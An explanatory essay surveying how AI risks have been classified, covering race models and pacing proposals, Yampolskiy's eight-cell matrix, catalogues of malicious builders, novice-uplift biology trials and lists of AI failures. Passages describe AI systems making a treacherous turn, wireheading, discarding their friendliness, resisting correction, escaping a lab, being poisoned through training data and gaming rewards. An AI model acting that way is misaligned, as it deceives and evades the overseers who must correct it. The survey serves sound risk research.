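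Researchers still disagree about what the racers stand to gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reject the payoff of 4 for racing alone. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this power would also give a rival good reason to attack the project before it was finished, make losing control of the system catastrophic for its owner too, and allow whoever ran it to overthrow democracy at home. If these dangers reduce the value of racing alone to, say, 2.5, a state does best by holding back as long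 as it trusts the other to do the same.

Trusting an agreement requires a way to verify it. Katzke and Futerman think this could be done, because a superintelligence project would need enormous resources and would look different from civilian AI. Shulman and Armstrong were much more pessimistic about verification in 2011. The size of modern data centres supports Katzke and Futerman's view, though civilian and dangerous research may share the same facilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would bring complete domination, and in 2025 they did not think states were yet racing to AGI. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) likewise argues that going fast is not clearly in anyone's interest, even if the people involved say they are racing.

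These arguments change how we should read the 2013 result about information. In the model, teams learn about each other's capability and cannot make agreements. Information about conduct is different, because evidence that a rival is holding back makes it safer to hold back too. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies shift computing power away from making AI more capable and disclose how they use it, with independent auditors checking the disclosures. They estimate that this could delay an intelligence explosion by about a year if it began in January 2027. The same disclosures could also reveal how close a rival is, which is the kind of knowledge that increases the danger in the model.

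A leading company slowed down late in 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic, which he runs, had delayed pretraining its next model (the first and longest stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment with human intentions. He called this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had judged in September that Anthropic was winning. The 2013 model predicts that a leader will give up some of its lead for safety, as Anthropic did, although one case is weak support. However, the model does not include persuasion, and Karpf noted that Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably when Amodei first called for a slower pace.

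When one company delays its next model, other research continues, so a rule that applies to every new model may achieve more. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) studied a rule that companies must wait before using a new model for their own AI research. They used a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted, delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days.

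In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the same group, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. But Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is far too short for this without an international agreement. The reasoning is close to that of the 2013 model, in which a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows, unless enmity falls.

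### Why competition did not become a category

By 2018, writers had described competition as a danger in some detail, using a mathematical model, economic scenarios and military examples. But none of them classified it as a separate kind of AI risk, partly because they mostly treated it as something that makes other dangers worse. In the 2013 model, the disaster is an accident in the winner's system, and enmity only changes how likely it is. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) still treats competition this way. It lists loss of control, misuse and economic disruption as risks, then adds that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make them more acute.

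Competition also fits badly into a list organised by who or what is at fault, because every team in the model makes a sensible choice given what the others are doing. The winner takes too few precautions, but another team in its place would have done the same, so replacing its engineers would not help. The remedies that Armstrong and colleagues suggested, such as mergers and trust, concern relations between teams. Multipolar outcomes are hard to place for a different reason. The term describes who holds power after a transition, not what goes wrong. Alexander moved his own scenario back into an existing category, writing that once software runs the companies, the political problem of regulating them becomes the technical problem of Friendly AI.

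Writers who gave competition its own heading were usually not classifying risks. Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, discussed the principle of "Race Avoidance", that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) came closer to a classification of risks that covered competition, because their table of catastrophes included a column for interactions between AIs. In July 2018, a reading list by Zwetsloot organized work on AI and international security under headings from international relations, such as bargaining, deterrence, verification and arms control. In February 2019, he and Dafoe proposed structure as a way of looking at AI risk in general.

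## 2015: sorting dangerous AI by cause and by time

In a 2015 paper, Yampolskiy asked how a single AI system comes to be dangerous, rather than how the builders of AI compete. He posted the paper online that November and presented it the following February at a workshop on AI, ethics and society in Phoenix, Arizona. He thought the least likely path was probably the one shown in films, where a robot becomes self-aware, rebels and decides to destroy humanity, and he set out to classify the others.

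### The matrix

Yampolskiy sorted dangerous systems by when they acquired their undesirable properties (pre-deployment or post-deployment) and by what caused this. He called three of the four causes external. "On purpose" covers deliberate actions, "by mistake" covers the side effects of poor design, and "environment" covers miscellaneous cases related to the system's surroundings. The fourth cause, "independently", is internal and means that the system modified itself. Two times and four causes make eight cells, which he lettered a to h. Each entry below is one of his examples.

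| When the AI became dangerous | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | a: someone sabotages the code during development | c: the makers give it goals that conflict with human values | e: astronomers receive its code from space | g: it grows from a simple "seed" by improving itself, and drops its built-in rules |
| Post-deployment | b: a hacker flips a sign in its goal function | d: it misreads a command | f: a cosmic ray flips a bit in its memory | h: it passes every test for years, then makes a treacherous turn |

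### Dangerous on purpose or by mistake

Cell a contains systems that people deliberately make dangerous before release. Some are weapons, such as military drones and software for attacking computer networks. In 2015 a person still decided whether a military robot would kill, but Yampolskiy considered this a logistical limitation that could disappear at any time. Other systems begin as ordinary projects, but an insider with access, such as a programmer, a tester or even a janitor, sabotages them. Criminals might also build an AI to run illegal markets or trade on inside information, so that the program commits the crime and its maker avoids legal responsibility.

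In this cell, Yampolskiy noted that someone could deliberately train an AI on wrong or unsafe data. In the earlier lists, bad training data was an honest error, as in Yudkowsky's story about the tanks. Yampolskiy's point is still relevant because modern AI systems learn most of their behavior from data, so an attacker who can choose some of that data may not need to touch the code.

In cell b, people corrupt a safe system after its release. A user might lie to it or order it to do something illegal. Yampolskiy expected companies to sell general AI software to which buyers would "just add goals", which would make such orders easy to give. People use language models much like this in 2026. A hacker might do more damage with a smaller change. Changing one plus sign to a minus could make an AI that is trying to reduce cancer cases try to cause as many as possible. An AI that cares about its own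 survival, or about a particular person, could also be blackmailed.

Cell c contains the mistakes that writers on AI risk had discussed most, including bugs, badly weighted goals and goals that ignore human safety. Yampolskiy added less familiar ones. Engineers might base an AI on a computer copy of an unvetted person's mind, giving that person's greed and envy far more power. They might teach a machine to respond emotionally, making its decisions less rational. Or they might build a system that resists correction, which would prevent them from fixing any other mistakes they found later.

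The errors in cell d appear once people use the system. Yampolskiy borrowed a well-known example from speech recognition, in which "recognize speech using common sense" sounds like "wreck a nice beach you sing calm incense". If a computer read its user's thoughts to save them the trouble of speaking, it might carry out their subconscious desires or even their nightmares. Other systems in this cell understand their task but pursue it too far. Artificial lawyers find dangerous loopholes, artificial accountants bring down the economy, and an AI that protects humanity acts like an overly strict parent. Even an AI that only answers questions might seize more computing power to answer them.

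### What "environment" meant

Yampolskiy used "environment" to mean physical surroundings and unknown sources. The column does not include market pressure or military rivalry, which readers who know the 2019 triad may expect. Cell e is for an AI that people obtain as a complete package without designing it. They might find it by searching possible programs at random, copy it from an animal's brain, or produce it by running inactive DNA as if it were computer code.

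People might also receive a dangerous AI from space. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, listens for signals from other civilisations, and a signal could contain a program. Turchin had examined this scenario in 2013 in *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*. He traced the idea to Fred Hoyle's story "A for Andromeda" and argued that a high proportion of such signals might be dangerous, but he did not propose a ban on listening.

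Cell f has only one kind of example. A manufacturing defect or a cosmic ray occasionally changes a single bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back. If one bit recorded whether an AI was friendly, such a change could make it unfriendly. Yampolskiy conceded that this was highly unlikely, but wanted engineers to address it because the probability is not zero. Yampolskiy (2023) still illustrated the environment column with "Soft errors, SETI" in his webinar slides, *人工智能领域的安全、防御与未来*. A soft error is a random change to stored data that leaves the hardware intact.

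These cases probably don't need a column of their own. If hostile aliens wrote the program, it would fit under "on purpose", and if astronomers ran an unknown program on a computer with an internet connection, that would fit under "by mistake". Otjacques (2019), in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions*, considered all eight cells for machine learning and knew of no real case for cell e. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) uses a similar matrix with only the columns "on purpose" and "by mistake".

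Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, reached a similar view when they tried to use the column. They collected risks from published frameworks, eventually 1,725 from 74 documents, and started from Yampolskiy's matrix to classify them by cause. In a trial, their coders found that they used "environment" only when a description named no one who had acted. Two quite different dangers could therefore share the label just because neither description named an actor.

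### Self-improvement and groups of AIs

In cell g, an AI becomes dangerous while it is still growing towards superintelligence. Yampolskiy thought recursive self-improvement was one of the most likely ways to build such a system. Along the way, it might become self-aware, free-willed or emotional and stop following its rules. This is close to the film plot he had called the least likely path, and he did not reconcile the two judgements. The growing system might also need so many resources that obtaining them would harm life on Earth, regardless of its attitude towards people.

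Cell h begins with failings that resemble human ones. An AI might deceive itself, or it might "wirehead", which means tampering with its own reward signal to get the reward without doing the task. An AI with emotions might steal from the rich and give to the poor, like Robin Hood. More worryingly, a self-improving AI might compare its beliefs with reality, decide that its friendliness was an irrational bias, and remove it. The treacherous turn is also in this cell.

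Yampolskiy also remarks briefly that groups of AIs may be dangerous even if each member is safe. Few people classifying AI risks have taken this up. Only 7 percent of the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues collected mention risks from several AIs interacting. Their coders did not count Yampolskiy's paper among that 7 percent, perhaps because the remark is so brief.

Later research supports Yampolskiy's remark. Slattery and colleagues describe an experiment with driving models, some trained on American conventions for giving way to emergency vehicles and others on Indian ones. All the models were trying to clear a path, but they blocked traffic in 77.5 percent of scenarios. The experiment also shows that Yampolskiy put the remark in the wrong column. He uses "independently" to mean that a system modifies itself, and the driving models did not need to do that to block the road. They blocked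 it because somebody had put incompatible systems on it together.

### Earlier lists and the claim to be first

Yampolskiy wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, this was the first attempt to classify the pathways to malevolent AI systematically. He cited two earlier writers who had classified something else. One was Özkural, whose *Godseed* (2014) described eleven general goals that a very powerful AI might have and tried to order them by increasing risk. The list runs from preserving and spreading life and culture throughout the universe to maximising the AI's own capital.

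The order proved hard to defend, because even the AI at the safe end might "decimate humans to heal the earth" if people threatened other life. An AI that wants only to become wiser might torture people to measure how much pain they can stand. Özkural concluded that the line between benevolent and malevolent goals is not clear-cut. The essay explicitly ignores how the AI became so intelligent. Most of the goals it lists would belong in cell c of the matrix, because the makers choose them in advance and mean no harm. Özkural's list therefore adds detail to one of Yampolskiy's cells but hardly overlaps with the others.

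The other writer, Turchin (2015), sorted failures in *A Map: AGI Failures Modes and Levels* by the AI's stage of development: before it improves itself, while it is breaking out of confinement, and after it has taken over the world. He included late failures in which the AI stops. For example, it might realise that its goals are arbitrary and decide that the best way to perform a meaningless task is not to perform it. A reader pointed out that stopping could also be a disaster if the AI was running all the machines that people depended on.

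Stages of development can be more useful than a release date for deciding when to look for danger. Turchin repeated an argument by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that an AI would probably acquire bad goals before it began to improve itself. People would then have a short period to notice those goals before the AI could hide them. But Turchin pointed out that many goals look harmless on a small scale. A thousand paperclips are useful, a trillion are useless, and a plan to make 10³⁰ of them threatens our existence. Someone who inspected a paperclip-making AI during that short period might not recognize its goal as dangerous.

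Yampolskiy's claim to be first is fair if read narrowly. Yudkowsky had already divided failures by cause, but his philosophical and technical failures both belong in the "by mistake" column. Yampolskiy combined cause with time and covered malice as fully as error. The few people working on such schemes knew one another's work. Turchin, Seth Baum and Tony Barrett all commented on a draft of the paper, and Baum and Barrett later produced their own classification.

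### One fault in several cells

A good taxonomy gives each case one place, but Yampolskiy admitted that most of his problems could appear in several cells. He said he had put each one where it was most likely to occur. For example, he put the flipped sign in cell b because he imagined a hacker changing it. If a programmer had typed the wrong sign by mistake before release, it would belong in cell c. Otjacques gives an inverted sign caused by a hardware error as an example for cell f. The AI would behave identically in all three cases, so anyone classifying it would have to find out how the sign came to be wrong.

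Some of Yampolskiy's own placements are also questionable. IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, began to swear after learning from a dictionary of slang. He mentioned this under "independently", although people had chosen the dictionary. In a later experiment, researchers stuck stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier took it for a speed-limit sign in every test. Otjacques put this experiment in cell b. The attack happens after release, but it exploits a weakness that already existed. A manufacturer trying to prevent such attacks would probably look for the weakness, and might prefer to call the case a design mistake.

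Many of these overlaps arise because the four causes mix two distinctions. "On purpose" and "by mistake" describe whether somebody intended the danger, while "environment" and "independently" describe where it came from. If a system improves itself into something dangerous because its makers set it up badly, it fits under both "by mistake" and "independently". The coders who worked with Slattery and colleagues found "cause" too broad for the same reason, so the team replaced it with separate questions about who or what acted and whether the outcome was intentional.

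This change also made it possible to classify an AI's intentions. At first, Slattery and colleagues translated every case in the "independently" column as unintentional. In their finished database, however, they classified 52 percent of the risks about AIs pursuing their own goals as intentional, meaning that the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal. The treacherous turn is a good example, since the AI plans it. Yampolskiy's matrix has a column for people who do harm on purpose, but does not distinguish an AI that plans harm from one that causes it unintentionally.

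A real pathway may also run through several cells. For example, engineers might give an AI a poor goal (c), a thief might steal the AI and remove its safeguards (b), and it might then improve itself until nobody can stop it (h). If any combination of the eight cells is possible, there are 2⁸ − 1 = 255 combinations, ignoring the order of events. Yampolskiy allowed for part of this when he wrote that problems might enter a system at both stages. But he gave each example in the paper only one letter, which cannot show that the theft mattered only because the goal was already poor.

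### Before and after deployment

The matrix sorts systems in time by when they acquired their undesirable properties, but Yampolskiy did not apply this rule consistently. Cell d includes bugs, design mistakes and misaligned goals that nobody detected before release. These flaws already existed before release, even if their effects appeared later, so by his own rule they belong in cell c. The treacherous turn has the same problem, since the AI may have had its dangerous goals before release.

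Another example in cell b is even harder to place. Yampolskiy describes an unsafe AI that researchers are testing in a secure laboratory and never intend to deploy. Hackers, or activists who believe that intelligent machines should be free, help it escape. The AI was dangerous from the start, and it is never deployed in his sense. The escape lets it affect the outside world, but the matrix does not record this kind of access.

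He recognised that the distinction was "very blurry" for AIs that improve themselves, and suggested dividing their history at the point where they exceed human intelligence. This changes what the rows mean in the last column. A superhuman AI that has never left the laboratory moves from cell g to cell h, while a weak AI that customers already use and that keeps improving itself moves from h to g.

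In the database that Slattery and colleagues built, the time axis is least informative for the dangers that most concerned the early writers, those of AIs pursuing their own goals. They recorded 18 percent of these risks as arising before deployment and 33 percent as arising after it. Another 48 percent covered both periods or gave no clear time. The axis works much better for fraud and scams, 94 percent of which they placed after deployment, since a swindler needs a working system.

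### Races, careless releases and harmful successes

Yampolskiy's matrix is formally comprehensive, because its "environment" column includes miscellaneous cases and can take whatever the other columns leave out, but it doesn't always classify a danger usefully. In the race model of 2013, the winning team skips precautions to stay ahead, and its AI causes a disaster. Because the AI was poorly designed, the disaster belongs in cell c, along with the mistakes of a team that had no rivals and no time pressure. That label leaves out the race that led to the poor design.

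Slattery and colleagues had trouble classifying competition even with their revised questions. They attributed 65 percent of the risks under "competitive dynamics" to people, but classed 40 percent as intentional and 45 percent as unintentional. For more than half, they could not specify whether the risk arose before or after deployment. These risks make up only about one percent of their database, so the exact figures mean little. Still, we would expect a roughly even split between intentional and unintentional when people deliberately do something risky and hope that nothing goes wrong.

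A careless release raises the same problem even without a rival. Imagine that a company knows its AI has failed a safety test and sells it anyway to meet a deadline. "On purpose" seems too strong, because the decision is deliberate but nobody wants the AI to be dangerous, and "by mistake" is too weak, because the managers knew the test result. It is also unclear which row to use, since the flaw existed before the release but the managers' decision was to release the AI.

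Other systems do harm by working as their makers intended. Yampolskiy's example is an AI that the Islamic State correctly designs to enforce sharia law. People in the West may consider it malevolent, and the Islamic State might think the same of an AI that enforces liberal democracy. He put both in cell c, although each would do what its makers wanted and only their opponents would say that something had gone wrong. He also called technological unemployment a mild danger within his taxonomy but did not assign it a cell. An employer who replaces workers with machines usually intends to save money, and the workers lose their jobs even if the machines work properly.

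The intended use of a harmless system can also be harmful. If a government orders an ordinary translation program to search private letters for signs of dissent, the closest match is cell b, which includes orders to act against others, but the program itself hasn't changed. Yampolskiy asked how an AI becomes dangerous, which suggests that the danger is a property of the AI. Here the danger depends on who gives the orders, and the same program might be safe again under a new government.

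The matrix also doesn't show which risks to prioritize, and it gives a message from aliens as much space as a misaligned goal. As Otjacques points out, it is meant to include every path to a dangerous system, regardless of how likely the path is or how severe the damage would be.

Some cells do suggest a remedy. Companies can restrict access to their code to prevent sabotage, and systems can confirm spoken commands before acting on them and use error-correcting memory to protect against cosmic rays. Yampolskiy left remedies to his survey with Sotala, but there they had assumed that owners mean well. The "on purpose" column covers owners who don't, and he considered a deliberately dangerous AI the hardest kind to defend against.

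## 2016: catalogues of people who might build harmful AI on purpose

Malice has only one column in Yampolskiy's matrix, but his paper mainly argued that people who deliberately design harmful AI are the most important problem in AI safety. He was partly replying to critics he called "AI risk deniers", who said that the predicted dangers were side effects of particular designs and might never appear in a finished system. That objection has some force against warnings about accidental bugs, but none against warnings about bugs that designers add deliberately.

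He added that a malicious designer can include any of the faults that other people introduce by accident, or several at once, so an AI designed this way would be the most dangerous kind. He thought people could do little about such systems once AI was widespread, and little to prevent them until the law treated building them as a crime. In 2016 he and others began to list who might try to build them.

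### Eleven kinds of builder

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, followed the example of computer security researchers, who publish the weaknesses they find as well as tools for defence. AI safety researchers had written hundreds of papers on how to make a safe machine, but Pistono and Yampolskiy knew of none on how someone might make a malevolent one. They kept their account general and left out details that were not obvious, had no quick fix and would help a wrongdoer. They also asked anyone who discovered a new problem to publish a solution first.

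The comparison with security is weaker than it looks. When a researcher reports a flaw in a web browser, the company releases a fix that most users want, but somebody building a harmful AI will not install one. Publishing the ways someone might build harmful AI mainly helps honest people who can act on the information, such as a company worried that an employee might sabotage its model.

The catalogue lists eleven kinds of people and organisations, most of whom want some advantage. Militaries want dominance, governments want control over their people or rivals, and corporations want a monopoly. "Villains" want to take over the world, hackers want information or resources, and criminals want a program that takes the risk and the blame for them. Doomsday cults want to bring about the end of the world. The list also includes suicidal people, psychopaths who want a place in the history books,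 unethical safety researchers who might build a dangerous AI to justify their funding, and AI risk deniers who might ignore precautions to prove that AI is safe.

Few of these people want to destroy the world, but Pistono and Yampolskiy point out that wanting to control others is reason enough to want a malevolent AI. The deniers, however, mean no harm, so a disaster they caused would be an accident. The paper's definition of an unfriendly AI also covers systems that are merely indifferent to human needs, which is how most writers imagined an AI would behave if it went wrong by mistake.

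The paper discusses two warning signs at length, secrecy and a lack of oversight. Pistono and Yampolskiy wanted a board of experts to examine research proposals and identify those that might lead to AGI. They expected malicious groups to resist such a board, and thought at least one country would probably stay outside any treaty. They also distrusted closed source code because outsiders cannot inspect it. But open code lets people who could never have built an AI turn a safe one into a harmful one. They leaned towards openness, because historically more people have repaired software than attacked it, but admitted the solution was unclear.

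Neither secrecy nor a lack of oversight is good evidence of malice. Ordinary companies keep their code secret to protect their business, and Pistono and Yampolskiy describe both as mistakes that careless designers make. An inspector who discovered a secret project with no oversight would have good reason to look closer, but could not yet tell whether its owners were malicious, careless or afraid of competitors.

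The paper ends by ranking harms, from seizing resources through total surveillance and slavery to human extinction and the destruction of the planet. It does not match these harms to the people on its list. A corporation that wants a monopoly, for example, still needs customers, so it has no reason to want most of these harms.

### Error and terror

Émile Torres tried to connect actors with the harms they might cause. In *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* (2016), Torres argued that technology rarely causes a global disaster unless someone uses it, so anyone estimating the danger needs a taxonomy of agents as well as a list of weapons. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) illustrated this with two imaginary worlds. In the first, nearly everybody has access to many weapons that could destroy the world, but everybody is peaceful. The second has only one such weapon, available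 to a quarter of the population, but it is more dangerous because everybody there is a psychopath.

*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) gives the fullest version of the taxonomy. Torres divides catastrophes into terror, which an agent causes on purpose, and error, which an agent causes by accident. To identify the agents of terror, Torres asks who would press a doomsday button if everyone on Earth had one. Someone who wants human extinction must want to die and want everyone else to die too. This rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and live in it afterwards. Some of them might still cause what Torres calls stagnation, a permanent and severe decline that people survive.

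| Type of agent | Why it might act | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | People stand between it and its goal | Extinction or stagnation |
| Idiosyncratic actors | They turn a personal grievance against the whole world | Extinction or stagnation |
| Ecoterrorists | They want to save nature from people, or to end industrial civilisation | Extinction or stagnation |
| Religious terrorists | They believe the world must end to be saved | Mostly stagnation so far, since no major group has wanted everyone dead, itself included |
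| Rogue states | They want territory and power | Stagnation under a permanent dictatorship |

Torres later added negative utilitarians, who think that morality is about minimising suffering. Some versions of this view imply that it would be best if nobody existed. Such distinctions could help the police know what preparations to look for, because a person who wants everyone dead would choose different means from one who wants only to end industry.

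AI fits awkwardly into this scheme. Torres treats narrow AI as a tool and a human-level AI as an agent that makes its own decisions. If programmers deliberately built a hostile superintelligence, both they and the machine would be agents of the same catastrophe. A superintelligence that killed people to use their atoms would also be hard to classify as terror or error, because it would know what it was doing but have no particular wish to harm anyone.

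Torres thought far more people could destroy the world by accident than would do it on purpose. Suppose 500 people have a doomsday button, and each has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one presses it within a decade is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. The result depends heavily on the assumed error rate, and falls to about 5 percent if each person's chance is 0.01 percent.

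The same example can be used to estimate the risk of terrorism. If one person in a million would press the button deliberately, 500 people chosen at random have only about a 0.05 percent chance of including one, but ten million people would include about ten. *The map of agents which may create x-risks*, a similar catalogue, concludes that once dangerous technology is widely available, only the number of people who have it matters, not their exact motives. If so, a detailed list of motives is most useful while access is still limited.

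Terror can also lead to error, because a state that wants to defeat its enemies without ending civilisation may misjudge how much force it can safely use. Torres argued in August that higher intelligence gives little protection against mistakes, since humans are the most intelligent species on Earth and caused climate change. Even a friendly superintelligence might therefore destroy us by accident. In December, however, Torres cited studies that link intelligence with fewer accidents and suggested enhancing human intelligence as a safeguard. Both arguments could be right if more intelligent agents make fewer mistakes but can make larger ones.

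*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) sorts agents by whether they want mass death, the end of civilisation, a global war or human extinction. Torres also proposed combining this approach with Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", meaning those who would be most responsible if a catastrophe happened. These could include an organisation that never wanted a catastrophe, which a search for people willing to press a doomsday button would miss.

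### Severity is not probability

Yampolskiy's argument shows that the worst deliberately harmful AI could be at least as bad as the worst accidental one, but it doesn't address how likely either is. If, for illustration, an accidental catastrophe had a 5 percent chance and a deliberate one a 0.1 percent chance, the deliberate one would have to be fifty times as bad to deserve equal concern. If the accident would kill everyone, a deliberate catastrophe could not kill more people, so it could be much worse only by causing enormous suffering, a possibility that writers on s-risks soon took up.

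His reply to the critics also replaces one uncertainty with another, since a deliberate fault requires somebody able and willing to introduce it. A malicious designer faces the same technical difficulties as everyone else. If engineers cannot reliably give an AI good goals, a cult probably cannot reliably give it bad ones, and any harm from an AI that ignores the cult's wishes would again be an accident. Sabotage is easier because the saboteur only has to make something fail, but it requires access to a project that already works.

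Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, found that terrorists who wanted to harm all of humanity have had far more ambition than ability. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to start an apocalyptic war and looked for nuclear weapons, biological weapons and an earthquake machine. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed thirteen people. Among eight billion people, some will certainly want to end the world, but one person can do less than a group. A group needs a shared ideology, and few ideologies call for human extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman therefore consider it extremely unlikely that terrorists will destroy humanity in the near to medium term.

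Kallenborn and Ackerman were less sure about superintelligence, because nobody knew what building one would require. If it takes a huge data centre, terrorists will struggle to build one, though a radicalised employee might misuse their employer's. If a laptop is enough, many more people could try, and they could ignore the research on making AI safe. Kallenborn and Ackerman also describe a government that responds to a terrorist attack by hastily removing a superintelligence's safeguards and using it to pursue the terrorists. If the AI then went out of control, the terrorists would have helped to cause the catastrophe even though they had not used AI themselves.

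Many of the harms in these catalogues could happen without malice. Pistono and Yampolskiy discuss mass unemployment as an opportunity for a malevolent AI, but ordinary cost-cutting could cause it.

### Building a harmful AI and using an ordinary one

Discussions of deliberate harm often group building an AI that has harmful goals with using an ordinary AI to do harm. Yampolskiy's matrix separates the two only roughly, by putting malicious development before deployment and dangerous orders after it. They need different remedies. A company that runs an AI service can refuse a user's requests, watch for suspicious activity and close the account. These measures don't affect someone who builds a private system, although limits on computing power or better protection against theft might. Designing an AI to do what its user wants also doesn't protect against a user who intends harm.

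Some cases fall between the two. In 2023 someone set up ChaosGPT, an AI agent with the explicit goal of destroying the world. The user had built a malevolent agent from an ordinary commercial language model. Yampolskiy had predicted similar software, to which buyers would just add goals.

Later categories of misuse make the distinction even less clear. A 2018 report on malicious use focused on people who use AI as a tool, but Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* counts any existential catastrophe that results from human decisions about AI, as long as the AI is not working against its operators. This includes wars, permanent dictatorships, and a slow decay in which people become addicted to virtual companions, even if nobody intends harm. It would also include a cult's AI that exterminated humanity on the cult's orders, but the label "misuse" would not show that the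 cult had designed the AI for this purpose.

### Evidence from novices in the laboratory

The best experimental evidence on deliberate harm concerns the use of ordinary AI. In mid-2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on biology tasks involving skills that are useful in medicine but could also help someone make a weapon. Half could use leading language models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

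Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. Forecasters had expected 27 percent of those with language models and 12 percent of those without to succeed. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

The result is reassuring but does not prove that the models were useless. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also warned against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate.

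Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models answered biology problems 4.16 times as accurately as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often scored even higher without the novices, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

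The two studies seem to suggest that practical skill is the main obstacle, since the models helped on paper but hardly at all in the lab. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans make this less certain in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a newer analysis of the trial's transcripts and notebooks. In one task, 56 people with language models appeared to have planned correctly, but only 12 succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41 percent, rather than 21 percent. But those 29 may have been the more skilled participants, so the higher figure may not apply to everyone.

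Bad advice from the models explains part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. If newer models do make up for that inexperience, this will matter most for the cults and lone attackers in the 2016 catalogues, because militaries and governments could already hire experts.

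## 2016 to 2019: timelines of AI failures as evidence about future AI

The 2016 catalogues of malicious builders mostly covered things that had not happened yet, but in October of that year Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, listed sixteen dated failures of AI systems and drew conclusions from them about future AI. (The second author, M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, is evidently a joke about the company's spelling checker.) Yampolskiy (2019), in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, made the same argument in a journal and called the collection a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures.

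### Sixteen failures

Yampolskiy wanted to separate AI failures from software bugs, which have always existed, and from the fatal accidents that industrial robots have caused since the early days of the technology. He defined AI failures as mistakes made by the intelligence that a system is supposed to have. He excluded hacking and other deliberate causes, and listed only the first occurrence of each kind of failure. He thanked his Facebook and Twitter contacts for suggesting examples, so the list probably did not come from a systematic search. Seven of the sixteen cases illustrate its range.

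| Year | Failure | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | The General Problem Solver, a research program, could not solve real-world problems | Too little ability |
| 1982 | A program meant to make discoveries discovered how to cheat | A way to score well without doing the task |
| 1983 | An early-warning system reported a nuclear attack that was not happening | False alarm |
| 2010 | Share-trading software caused a "flash crash" | Programs reacting to one another |
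| 2011 | An assistant told to "call me an ambulance" began to call its user Ambulance | Misunderstood language |
| 2015 | A robot that handled car parts grabbed and killed a man | Industrial accident |
| 2016 | A chatbot on Twitter became abusive | Bad lessons from users |

The paper also mentions failures from experiments. A program learning to ride a bicycle rode in circles around its target, another paused a game so it could not lose, and a third kept touching a soccer ball to earn credit for possession. In each case the designers had rewarded something that only partly matched what they wanted.

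Yampolskiy did not follow his own rules closely. He had excluded accidents with industrial robots, but the 2015 death looks like one. Some users had deliberately taught the chatbot, Microsoft's Tay, to be offensive, which is an intentional cause. In his survey with Sotala, he wrote that automated trading had only contributed to the flash crash, but here he writes that it caused the crash. The paper also lists one Go match twice, as an achievement because a program beat a world champion and as a failure because the program lost one of the games.

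### The inference to general AI

Yampolskiy's argument from this list has four steps:

1. An AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it.
2. Failures will become more frequent and more serious as AI becomes more capable.
3. AGI can do everything that narrow systems do, so it will fail in all the ways they fail, in combinations of those ways, and in new ways of its own.
4. A single failure of a superintelligence could be a catastrophe that nobody gets a chance to put right.

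Yampolskiy explained the last step by contrasting superintelligence safety with cybersecurity. When a company's security fails, thieves may take some money or data, and in rare cases somebody may die. The company then repairs the weakness and tries again, so it aims to reduce the number of successful attacks. He thought narrow AI was in much the same position. But if the safeguards on a superintelligence fail, everyone may lose everything at once, so the only acceptable number of failures is zero. It would also be reckless to test a superintelligence the way companies test software, by releasing an almost-finished version to volunteers and asking them to report faults.

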